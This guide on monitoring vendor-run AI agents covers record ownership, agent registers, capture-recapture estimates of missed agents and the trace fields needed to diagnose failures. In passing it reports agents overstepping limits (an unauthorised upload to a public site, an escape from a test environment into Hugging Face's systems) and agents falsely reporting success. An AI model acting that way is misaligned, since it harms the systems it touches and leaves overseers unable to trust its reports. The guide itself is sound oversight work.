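# Monitoring AI agents run by vendors: obtaining usable records and measuring coverage

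## What vendor-managed agents are and who holds their records

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to pursue a goal by acting in other software. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about unpaid bills, an agent can open the accounting system, find the bills and write to the people who owe the money. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses only three parts, which makes it easier to see where records come from. The model does the reasoning, a tool framework carries out actions, and a control loop connects the two. The control loop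 is ordinary program code that sends prompts to the model, reads the replies and starts the tools. The control loop and the tool framework make up the agent software.

Definitions of "agent" vary a good deal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used products and set four conditions: a product must make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue a high-level goal through several steps, change things in its environment, and cope with vague instructions. The ability to change things matters most for monitoring, because somebody may later have to explain the changes.

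A vendor-managed agent acts in a customer's systems or on a customer's data, while a supplier controls its software and model and often hosts them. The company that sells the agent usually gets the model from another supplier, since nearly all the products in the index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

### Three arrangements

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest division of who can see what, although its subject is how outsiders could use open sources to detect AI systems operating beyond human control. To do that, it sorts agents by where their traces end up. One of its categories is the agent that an organisation runs for itself, and two others involve a vendor's agent. A third vendor arrangement, the agent hosted on the vendor's own machines, needs adding to the scheme.

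A vendor may build an agent into a business application, such as an accounting or customer-service package. The customer can set the agent's access only as far as the vendor's set-up process allows. The same agent infrastructure may also serve hundreds of other clients.

A hosted agent carries out the user's task on a computer in the vendor's data centre. Cloud coding agents, for example, copy the customer's code to the vendor's machine, edit and run it there, and return the result. Staufer and colleagues describe ChatGPT Agent as having a virtual browser and a restricted command line on a hosted virtual computer.

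Finally, the vendor's program may run on the customer's own computers, though the vendor still controls the program and the model. Anthropic's Claude Code can work in a terminal window with direct access to local files, but it calls Anthropic's model over the network for every reasoning step.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee types "find overdue invoices and email the clients". The agent software adds its own instructions and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the model provider. The model cannot open an invoice itself, so it returns text that names a tool, here an invoice search, and the arguments to run it with. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider keeps a log of each call to the model for a limited time, with the input, the output, the time, a session identifier and the account that made the call. The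 provider cannot see the tools, the machine they run on or anything the agent does in the outside world.

The agent software now runs the search and can record the tool's name, the arguments and the result. This is an intent record, the agent software's account of what the agent tried to do. The accounting system separately records, for instance, that a certain user account read fourteen invoices at 10:02. This is an effect record, a record of what was changed or read, kept by the system where it happened. The fourteen invoices go to the model in a second call, and the model drafts fourteen emails. The agent software passes them to a mail tool, and the mail system logs the messages. A third model call produces a closing message to the employee that the agent has emailed the clients.

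Who first holds each of these records depends on the arrangement, though a vendor may pass on a copy.

| Step | Record that arises | Agent built into an application | Agent on the vendor's machines | Vendor's program on the customer's computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee makes the request | User, time, wording | Vendor | Vendor | Customer, if the program keeps a local log |
| Agent software calls the model | Input, output, time, session, account | Model provider and vendor | Model provider and vendor, often one company | Model provider; customer too, if the program keeps a copy |
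| Agent software runs a tool | Tool, arguments, result (intent record) | Vendor | Vendor | Customer, if the program keeps a local log |
| The computer carries out the step | Processes, files, network connections | Vendor | Vendor | Customer, if it monitors the operating system |
| Accounting system returns invoices | Account, items read, time (effect record) | Vendor, since the application is its own | Customer or its accounting supplier | Customer or its accounting supplier |
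| Mail system sends the emails | Sender, recipients, time (effect record) | Customer or its mail supplier; vendor, if the application sends the mail itself | Customer or its mail supplier | Customer or its mail supplier |
| Agent reports back | Closing message (intent record) | Vendor | Vendor | Customer, if the program keeps a local log |

The built-in agent is harder to check because its vendor may hold both the intent record and the effect record. The customer then has no independent record to compare them with until the agent touches a system outside the application. If the accounting vendor rents its model, the model provider's log lists the vendor's account and may contain nothing that identifies the customer.

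The customer is potentially much better placed to obtain records when the agent is a program on the customer's own computers. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the agent's screenshots, keyboard input and files stay in the customer's environment, and operating-system monitoring can capture file access and new processes even if the agent tampers with its own log. The "if" conditions in several of the table's cells still matter because the vendor's program determines what goes into the local log.

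### What a record contains

A log is a list of time-stamped entries that a system writes as it runs. Agents usually need a more structured record, because one request sets off many steps on several machines. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a documentation page for an open standard for producing and sending such records, explains the structure. A span records one step, with a start time, an end time and an identifier. Every span from the same run carries the same trace identifier, and every span except the first also carries its parent's identifier. A program can use these fields to rebuild the whole run as a tree, which is called a trace. The invoice request would produce one root span for the run, with three model calls and fifteen tool calls (one search and fourteen emails) beneath it.

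Some spans contain only metadata, which shows that a step happened, when, and under whose name. Others also contain content, meaning the prompt, the tool's arguments and the output. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which sets the names of the fields, treats the two differently. The agent's name, the model and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) are regular fields, to be filled in when available. The instructions and messages to the model are "Opt-In", so software that follows the conventions leaves them out unless somebody switches them on. This version of the conventions had the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry has since moved the fields to a separate repository, so details may change.

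In the example, metadata would show that the mail tool ran fourteen times shortly after 10:02, but not that one client had received another client's invoice.

### Intent records and effect records

An intent record is the account from the agent's side, and it can be wrong about what happened. The term "intent" implies nothing about motives. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) separates what an integration point "reported" from what a machine "observed". A shell command in an agent's trace does not prove that the corresponding process ran. In the invoice run, the mail tool might return without an error fourteen times while the mail system holds back two of the messages. The trace would then contain fourteen sent emails and the mail log twelve.

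A tool can also do more than its entry in the trace shows. It may start another program or touch an undeclared file, below the level that the agent software records. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, 2026) describes a case from the disclosures of misaligned agent actions that OpenAI began making in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but it uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site without authorisation to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A reader of the finished answer would have found correct data and a working citation. A record of network traffic would show the upload.

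Effect records, by contrast, establish what happened but not why, and sometimes not who was behind it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in the workflow of a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. The agent's trace might contain the unusual instruction that triggered these actions, which is a good reason to want both kinds of record.

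Wong and Chen warn against matching the two sets of records by time alone, since several agents may be active at the same moment. They think a false match can be worse than an acknowledged gap, because it can attribute one agent's actions to another.

### Why the vendor's customer gets less

An organisation that runs its own agent owns the control loop, so it can log every prompt before sending it and every reply, tool call and result as it arrives. The model provider keeps its own log of the calls, which some providers let business customers switch off, but the organisation hardly needs that log because it has handled every input and output itself. It cannot inspect the computation inside the model, but it can record nearly everything else if it is willing to pay for storage and deal with the privacy problems.

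For agents embedded in a vendor's product, Bollinger and colleagues describe a "filtered view" in which customers receive reports on their own activity through the vendor's reporting layer, while the records of the model calls belong to the vendor. They call the vendor the "deployer" and treat the customer as only a tool provider. EU law uses "deployer" for the customer, which can cause confusion in contract negotiations. Staufer and colleagues think both sides lack visibility, at least on platforms where businesses configure their own agents, because the platform cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the model's behaviour.

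A customer that buys a central management tool still depends on each agent's developer for records. Microsoft presents its Agent 365 platform as a way to manage third-party agents as well as its own, but requires developers to build in the record-keeping, so the customer gets only the records the developer has built in.

A single customer cannot detect some patterns, however good its reports are. Suppose an update makes the invoice agent email the wrong contact once in every few thousand runs. Each customer would notice at most one strange email and attribute it to bad address data. The vendor has all its customers' records and could spot the cluster within a day. According to Bollinger and colleagues, no client can see such cross-customer patterns, and the vendor has no obligation to disclose them.

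They base this division on a literature review and a small number of expert interviews, and they call their profiles of the arrangements a first attempt. They also point out that the literature describes the traces a system could produce but contains little on how many survive in practice. This evidence is enough to map who is in a position to see what, but not to establish what a particular vendor keeps.

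Vendors and model providers also have blind spots. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected the attack and began reconstructing what the agent had done, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its own evaluation. No one established where the attack had come from until the two investigations connected. Hugging Face was a victim, not a customer, but the evidence was split in the same way, with evidence about the model at OpenAI and evidence of its effects at Hugging Face.

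### Three problems for the customer

The customer first has to get the records. In two of the three arrangements, the intent record is created on the vendor's machines, and the customer gets it only if the product exports it or a contract or law requires the vendor to hand it over. Otherwise, the customer has to work from what it can collect itself.

The records must also be usable, and even complete logs may not be. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) constructs an example in which one agent works on two tasks at once and performs six actions across a file store, a chat system and a wiki. Every system logs its actions correctly, but the entries are consistent with more than one division of the work. One task may account for all the file-store actions and the other for the rest, or each task may have used both the file store and the chat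 system. The logs can't show which happened because no field links an action to the task that authorised it. Trace identifiers don't help, since one task can spread over several traces and one trace can contain actions from several tasks. Similarly, if two employees ask the invoice agent for help at the same moment, and it sends all its mail from one service account, the mail log alone cannot show whose request led to which email.

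The third problem is knowing what share of the agents' activity the records cover. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may operate outside the monitoring boundary of the agent system that uses them. If a log shows no activity, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have done something and no record arrived. To tell which, a customer needs a count of all the agents and actions that should be producing records. Few organisations can get this count from a vendor's dashboard. It has to start with a list of the agents they have.

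## Listing the agents that should be monitored

The customer should decide what counts as one agent before anyone starts searching, because the same software can be listed as one agent or as thousands. Otherwise the IT department may count products while the finance team counts the assistants it has set up, and nobody can combine the two lists.

### What counts as one agent

Suppose a company licenses one accounting package with a built-in agent. The finance team configures three versions, one to chase overdue invoices, one to check expense claims and one to answer suppliers' questions. On a busy morning, the vendor's servers run twelve copies at once. Over a month, employees start 2,000 sessions, each a separate piece of work that begins with a request. The company has one agent if it counts products, three if it counts configured agents, twelve if it counts running instances and 2,000 if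 it counts sessions.

The same monitoring can look good or bad depending on whether the company counts products, configured agents or sessions. If usable records arrive only for the invoice agent, which handles 1,800 of the 2,000 sessions, the company could correctly report that it covers its only agent product, one of its three configured agents, or 90% of its sessions.

Commercial tools also count agents differently. Microsoft's Defender security software counts each combination of user, device and agent type, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one person's laptop is a single entry. Entra, Microsoft's identity system, creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. In an example from Microsoft, a customer adds one "Sales Assistant Agent" blueprint and five sales teams deploy it, which produces five agent identities. According to Datadog Security Labs, a blueprint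 can have up to 250 identities in one customer's directory. The number of running instances can be higher still, with thousands running at once from a single configuration, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on identity standards for agents.

Listing agents also raises the question of whether many copies of one model are one agent or many. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, consults other companies' models and ends up on a defence contractor's network. They separate "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals. They want thick identity so that the law can penalise AI systems directly, but a company's register needs only thin identity.

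For most customers, the best unit to list is the configured agent, with one owner, one set of permissions and one place where it runs, because a person can answer for it and somebody can change its access or switch on its records. For programs on employees' computers, Defender's combination of user, device and agent type works well as the unit. The register can include a column for the product so that the company can still group entries by vendor.

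Instances, sessions and sub-agents (temporary helpers that an agent starts during a task) change too quickly to list in a register, so they belong in the activity records. Those records also need to show which agent started each sub-agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an identifier for each instance, partly because an ordinary access token cannot connect a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it.

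The list should also keep dormant agents until somebody has removed their permissions. In its usage statistics, Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* counts an agent as active if it is in production and, in the past 28 days, somebody has used it or it has run by itself. That works for measuring adoption, but under the same rule an agent that helps close the books every quarter would drop off a monitoring list for two months at a time while keeping its access to the accounts.

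### Where to look for agents

Every discovery source has gaps, and the gaps depend on where the agent runs.

| Source | Agent built into an application | Agent on the vendor's machines | Vendor's program on the customer's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and expense records | Show the application, seldom the agent | Show paid plans | Show paid plans |
| Single sign-on and OAuth grants | Show the application, seldom the agent | Show use through work accounts | Show use through work accounts |
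| Vendor's administration console | Often lists the agent | Lists agents under the company's account | Varies by vendor |
| Agent registry | Lists agents from connected platforms, or that someone enters | Same | Same |
| Software inventory | Nothing | Nothing, if the employee uses a browser | Shows products that the tool recognises |
| Network records | Show traffic to the application | Show traffic to the vendor's site | Show traffic to the model provider, not the program behind it |
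| Vendor's notices | Show that a function has become available | Same | Same |

Purchase and expense records are a good place to start because they show the vendor and the department that pays. They omit free plans and trials, though, and the bill for an accounting package may not list the agent inside it separately.

Built-in agents can appear without a purchase. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists plugins and "a SaaS feature toggle" among the ways this happens (SaaS, software as a service, is software that a vendor hosts and rents out). The vendor may announce the new function only in release notes or in a message to the product's administrator, who may see no reason to forward it. Collecting these notices in a shared mailbox takes little effort and makes them less likely to be missed. Somebody still has to check the product's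 settings to see whether the function is on, since a notice shows only that it exists.

Single sign-on lets employees use many services through one company account, and its logs show who used which service. An OAuth grant lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password, for example to read a calendar. The list of grants is particularly useful because it shows what each application is allowed to do as well as who authorised it. But it does not show which applications are agents, and an agent added to an application that already has a grant may not need a new one.

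Employees who use personal accounts don't appear in either place. Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), a survey of data security leaders, put the share of employees using personal credentials to access generative AI at work at 58%, up from 53% a year earlier. Respondents cannot easily observe this, but even if the true share were half as large, the sign-on logs would miss many employees.

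A vendor's administration console is usually the most direct source for a list of that vendor's own agents. But a company with thirty vendors may have thirty consoles, which is why a central registry is useful. Microsoft's Agent 365, which is also a source of records, has a registry that includes agents with a Microsoft agent identity, agents the customer registers, and "shadow agents", which employees use without the IT department's approval. In May 2026, Microsoft added a preview feature that imports agents from Amazon's Bedrock and Google Cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Someone still has to enter agents by hand if their platform has no such connection.

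Software inventories list what is on employees' computers, but only if the tool recognises it. Microsoft says Defender finds more than 20 named agents on Windows and macOS. Older inventories of installed programs may miss a coding assistant that exists only as an editor extension. An MCP server, which gives an agent access to a tool or data source, is harder to spot because it is usually added as a configuration entry. This point comes from The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), which promotes a security product that looks for such entries.

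Network records come from web proxies and similar tools that compare traffic with a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a tool cannot find applications missing from its catalogue, even when the catalogue is Microsoft's, which lists more than 31,000. The records show connections to a model provider but not which program made them, so an approved agent and an unapproved one look identical if they use the same provider. A laptop used at home may leave no record, and a model that runs on the laptop produces no outside traffic.

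### How well a scan of computers works

Canale and Soulis also built a detector for Windows and tested it on one computer with 12 programs that imitate agents and nine ordinary workloads. For comparison, they tried a rule based only on behaviour, which flagged certain kinds of program if they held a web connection and had started a command shell. It caught nine of the 12 imitation agents but also flagged four of the nine ordinary workloads, including the routine installation of a software package. Three of those four were copies of imitation agents, but the copies contacted a service with no AI. A rule that ignores which service a program contacts cannot distinguish these copies from the originals.

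Their own detector also checks whether the remote service belongs to a known AI provider. It found all 12 imitation agents in most runs and flagged none of the ordinary workloads. They acknowledge that this result is close to a best case, because they had corrected the detector after seeing some of the same cases and each scan began seconds after the program started.

Whether a scan finds an agent depends heavily on timing. One imitation agent, which called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls, showed up in only 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. If such an agent worked all day and each scan had the same independent chance of catching it, eight scans would find it about 98% of the time. Collecting results over several weeks before drawing up the list therefore makes sense. Repeated scans can still miss some agents. The detector missed one that ran for five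 seconds and exited before the scan, and another inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop.

Canale and Soulis exclude agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud, since these leave nothing on the laptop to find. A customer whose agents are mostly vendor-managed therefore has to find most of them through sign-on logs, OAuth grants, consoles and purchase records.

Scanning is also a form of workplace monitoring. Hourly results show when each person works with an agent, even if the scanner never reads a prompt. In France, companies with at least fifty employees must inform and consult the works council before introducing tools that can monitor staff, so the legal work should begin before the technical work.

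### What goes into the register

The register holds one entry for each configured agent. For the invoice agent, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier and name | FIN-014, overdue-invoice agent |
| Owner | Head of accounts receivable |
| Vendor | Accounting software company; another supplier provides the model |
| Place of running | Vendor's servers, inside the accounting package |
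| Permissions | Read invoices and client contacts; send email from the billing mailbox |
| Record feeds | Mail log; vendor's weekly activity report; no agent trace |
| Date of last record received | Mail log: 3 December 2026; activity report: 27 November 2026 |
| Found through | Purchase records; vendor's console |
| Status | In use |

The owner should be someone who can explain what the agent is for and has the authority to stop it. Entra has a similar field, the sponsor, for the person or group accountable for an agent, but Microsoft makes it optional. A company's own register should require an owner. Each entry also needs a fixed identifier, because people can change an agent's display name and the old name may remain in the logs.

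Each record feed needs its own date showing when records last arrived, filled in automatically from the incoming data. If the company kept only one date for the invoice agent, a daily mail log could keep that date current after the vendor's report had stopped arriving. An old date shows the owner which feed to check, though it doesn't prove that the feed has failed.

Incoming records can also reveal agents missing from the register. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a governance system for companies in which a program regularly compares the sources of incoming traces with the register. When the program finds an unknown source, it creates an entry with the status "pending review" and prompts an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level. It also records scans that find nothing. This method takes little extra work once traces are arriving, but it cannot find agents that send none, which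 are the ones a customer most needs to find.

Removing entries takes as much care as adding them. On the computer where Canale and Soulis tested their detector, three AI tools were no longer installed but had left folders behind, so a folder alone is not enough to keep an agent on the list. Background services belonging to two desktop agents ran whether or not anyone used them, so a running process does not show that a person uses the agent. Before retiring an entry, the owner should confirm that the agent's accounts, keys and OAuth grants are gone. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents.

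### What surveys show about unapproved agents

In the same survey, 82% of respondents reported that, during the past year, they had discovered at least one agent or workflow that security or IT staff had not known about. The Alliance's announcement overstates this result by saying that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents" in their environments. The agents were no longer unknown once discovered, and the category also includes automated workflows that may not be agents. An agent unknown to IT is also not necessarily one that the company prohibits.

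The sample was 418 IT and security professionals, who answered online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The more useful result may be that 68% of respondents said they had high visibility into their agents, although 41% had come across unknown agents more than once in the year.

In an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, with 445 responses from September and November 2025, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Zenity, another security vendor, paid for the survey and co-wrote it. The range is too wide to show how large the problem is in a typical organisation, and respondents could count only the agents they had noticed.

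Microsoft reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. The figure comes from a survey it commissioned from the research firm Hypothesis Group, which polled 1,725 data security leaders at companies with at least 500 employees, rather than the employees whose behaviour the figure describes. Microsoft cites its data security report as the source, but that report contains neither the figure nor the question behind it. It would not be safe to base a plan on this figure.

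Results also depend heavily on wording. Rubrik, a data security company, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and only 23% reported full visibility of their agents, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. "Full" is a much stricter standard than "high", which may explain much of the gap between this figure and Token's 68%.

Evidence from employees is broader but less specific. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 respondents in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules and 61% had avoided revealing their use. The study covers AI in general, including chatbots, but it suggests that a company that relies on asking its staff to declare their agents will get an incomplete list.

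### Estimating how many agents are still missing

A company can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing the results of two searches of its own, whereas surveys cannot provide that figure for a particular company. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Let n1 be the number of agents that one source finds, n2 the number that another source finds, and m the number that appear in both. The estimated total, N, is:

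N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a scan of laptops finds 120 agents and the sign-on logs contain 90, with 60 in both. The scan found two-thirds of the agents in the logs (60 of 90). If it also found two-thirds of the agents missing from the logs, the 120 it found are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 180. The company knows of 150 agents (120 + 90 − 60), so about 30 would remain undiscovered. A standard approximation for the sampling error gives a margin of roughly 18 on either side of the 180.

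The calculation assumes that appearing in one source does not make an agent more likely to appear in the other, but in practice it often does. A well-known product that an employee installs and signs in to with a work account will probably appear in both sources, while an obscure tool used through a personal account may appear in neither. This makes the overlap, m, larger than chance would produce, and because the formula divides by m, the estimate comes out too low. If the company had 240 agents and the two sources were independent, about 45 agents should appear in both. An overlap of 60 would lower the estimate to 180, which is 60 too few.

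In the extreme case, somebody compiles the second list from the first. All 90 agents on the second list then appear among the 120 on the first, the formula gives a total of 120, and the company concludes that it has found every agent. Canale and Soulis faced a milder version of this problem. Their detector agreed with a separate inventory script on all nine tools they checked, but they did not treat the agreement as independent confirmation because both programs read the same kinds of data.

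Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If ten of the 60 shared agents have different names in the two sources and nobody notices, m falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 216. Using sources that cover different places can also inflate the estimate. A laptop scan and a console for cloud agents may share almost no agents, and with an overlap of three the formula would give 3,600. Both sources must be able to find the same agents, count them in the same unit and cover the same period. Separate estimates for agents on laptops and agents on vendors' machines are usually better.

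A random sample makes a better second source than another automated list because an agent's chance of being included doesn't depend on how well known the product is. The company could pick fifty laptops at random and have someone examine each one by hand with its user. If the examiners found 40 agents and the scan had caught only 20 of them, the scan would be finding about half, and its 120 entries would suggest a total of about 240. The examiners can miss agents too, especially if users are reluctant to mention a tool, so even this figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

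## Deciding which records are enough

A register lists the agents a customer should monitor, but not how much the customer needs to know about each one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent querying a database but omits the query's arguments and the data returned, so nobody can work out afterwards what the agent looked up. The paper also proves a result about rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". If such a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the log cannot show whether the agent complied, however many entries it has. It therefore makes sense to write down the questions the records must answer before choosing the fields.

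### Five questions and the fields they need

Suppose a client complains that the invoice agent has sent it another client's invoice. The company will probably want to ask these five questions:

| Question | Minimum fields | Is metadata enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Did something go wrong? | Run identifier, time, final status, errors; the expected result and an effect record to compare it with | For crashes and refusals, yes; for failures that look like success, no |
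| Which step caused it? | Identifier, order and actor of each step; what the agent chose at that step; the document or list it chose from | No |
| Who authorised it? | Requesting user; every agent and account in between; the approval, with its time and scope; the recipient, amount or file | Mostly, but the approval has to match a few details of the action |
| What changed? | System, object, account and time; old and new values | It shows which object changed, but not how |
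| Did the agent pursue something it was not asked to do? | Wording of the request and standing instructions; permissions; tool arguments and results; blocked attempts; written reasoning, if available | No |

The authorisation question is easy to get wrong because agents often record their own approvals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) constructs a teaching case about a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under a user's name, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues the actual permissions, has no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the firm's claim that a person approves every such email.

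Under the policy in this case, an approval counts only if it precedes the email and names both the recipient and the attachment's digital fingerprint. To check an approval, the customer therefore needs to see the recipient and the fingerprint, but not the text of the email. A standard log may lack even these details. Zhao and colleagues point out that a draft internet standard for agent authorisation requires seven audit fields, which include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient.

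If several agents share the work, the log must also record the whole chain of delegation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that an entry naming only the last agent is insufficient. In the invoice case, such an entry might name a mail-sending helper but leave out the invoice agent that started it and the employee who made the request.

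### Failures that look like success

Metadata is good at catching crashes and timeouts because they leave an error or a failed status, but many agent failures leave neither. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines tools that return a well-formed reply with a standard HTTP success code but a wrong number. In its tests, agents without safeguards gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time.

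The agent can also make the mistake itself. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claims in its explanation to have excluded trial accounts, although the database query it ran included them. The query finishes normally, and the error is visible only in the query's text.

Agents sometimes report success when they have not done the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 36% ended with a claim of success. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. That check is a plausible explanation for the lower share, but three kinds of task are too few to prove it.

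Having another AI model read the trace did not help much. Advani tried five judge models with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. They dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but to train one, a customer needs effect records that show which past runs failed.

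Automated health checks have the same weakness. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal-assistant system with more than 4,000 software tests and 827 governance checks. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the automated checks kept passing during most incidents. This is one researcher's account of one system, but it fits the other evidence. Counting runs by their "completed" status is reasonable, but that status is poor evidence that an important task was done correctly.

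### Finding the step that caused a failure

The records that show a customer that a run failed may not show where the failure began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested this by giving AI models different versions of the same traces. The simulated agents had to update a particular record, such as a ticket or an order, and then check the result. In the faulty runs, one component, such as the planner or the memory, passed on a reference to the wrong record. The reference was valid, so nothing failed at that point. Several steps later, another component looked it up, the agent updated the wrong record, and the final check found a mismatch. The invoice agent would make a similar mistake if it picked the wrong client number early on and the mail system then delivered the invoice to that client without error.

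The 312 synthetic traces came from 96 clean runs and 216 faulty ones. The faulty runs formed 108 pairs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in where the wrong reference entered. Five models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) had to decide whether each run had failed and name the step where the fault began. The detection score in the table, F1, combines the share of failures that a model found with the share of its alarms that were correct.

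| Version of the trace | Detection score | Originating step found |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata, including tool arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Basic fields that fit OpenTelemetry or OpenInference, a related standard for AI software | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| All steps, with their content blanked out | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Only the order, type, status and links of the steps | 82.7–100% | 0% |

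With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both found 97.2% of the origins, while Qwen 3.7 Max found 33.8%, so good records are of limited use without a capable analyst. With the metadata and standard-format versions, at least 97.9% of the answers pointed to the mistaken update, where the damage became visible, rather than the origin. In the invoice case, an investigator who made the same error would examine the mail tool, which was working correctly.

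The standard-format result applies to the basic fields that Zhu and Pu selected. A customer who gets the vendor to switch on OpenTelemetry's optional content fields may do better.

Zhu and Pu then sorted the fields into seven groups and removed one group at a time. When they removed decision content, here the reference that a component had selected, all five models found the fault's origin in 0% of cases. Most of this is explained by the design of the pairs, because the two traces in a pair have faults that began at different steps but are identical once the selected reference is gone. The same answer can be right for only one of them, so even a perfect analyst could expect to find no more than half of the origins. The models did worse than that because 98.1% of their answers named the step that looked up the reference, which was never the origin.

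Decision content also needs context. Without the lists and documents that showed what each reference stood for, the models found between 9.0% and 66.0% of the origins. With a compact version containing the identity of each step, the decisions, those lists and documents, and the final check's expected and actual values, they found 86.1% to 100%. Removing the tools' inputs and the state changes from the full record did not reduce accuracy for four of the five models. A customer negotiating for records should therefore care more about which fields it gets than about the volume of data.

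The models also often named a single origin when the evidence could not support one. In another test, each pair of traces was identical, and the models were instructed to say when the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these traces, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Telling the models to first rule out other explanations lowered the first three rates to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9% but did not change the last two. A customer who gives a vendor's sparse activity report to an AI model and asks what went wrong may well get a confident answer that the report cannot support.

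These results come mainly from one family of artificial faults. A small trial with a different fault, in which a component accepted unreconciled evidence, gave similar results. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model tested, found 92% of 25 origins with full records and none without decision content. The origins of natural failures were much harder to find than those in the synthetic runs. On 218 traces of natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant, the five models found 9.6% to 24.3% of the decisive steps with full content and none with the content blanked out.

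Methods can also score well on benchmarks of this kind by exploiting simple patterns. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that much of the reported performance comes from such patterns, since the step labelled as decisive is usually the last one. This particular shortcut fails on *TelemetrySuffBench*, where a rule that always picks the final check never finds the origin.

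Its detection scores are much less informative. Every synthetic fault ended in a visible failure, so a model could often detect it from the final status alone. A score of 99.5% on these faults does not show whether a model could detect an agent that misuses its access and then reports success.

### How much of a decision six trace formats preserve

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) approached the problem from the vendors' side, with a pilot on six trace formats. A program searched a sample trace in each format for seven things: the inputs, the policy in force, the operator's identity, the limits of the agent's authority, its reasoning, the action it took and the state afterwards. Each item scored one point for full evidence and half a point for partial evidence.

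The samples for Amazon's Bedrock Agents and OpenAI's agent software scored 85.7%, or six points out of seven. Those for Anthropic's Claude and LangSmith, a tool for recording agent runs, scored 71.4%. Those for the Model Context Protocol and Google's Vertex Agent Engine, which exports OpenTelemetry data, scored 42.9%.

All six samples contained the agent's action, but none contained usable reasoning. Reasoning here means only the model's deliberation before it acts, so Bedrock's record of its routing and tool choices, for example, does not count. Only three samples included the policy in force, so the other three could not be used to check whether the agent had followed its rules.

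Samples with the same total score can differ in ways that matter to a customer. The Vertex and Model Context Protocol samples both scored 42.9%, but the Vertex sample identified the operator and not the limits of the agent's authority, while the Model Context Protocol sample did the reverse.

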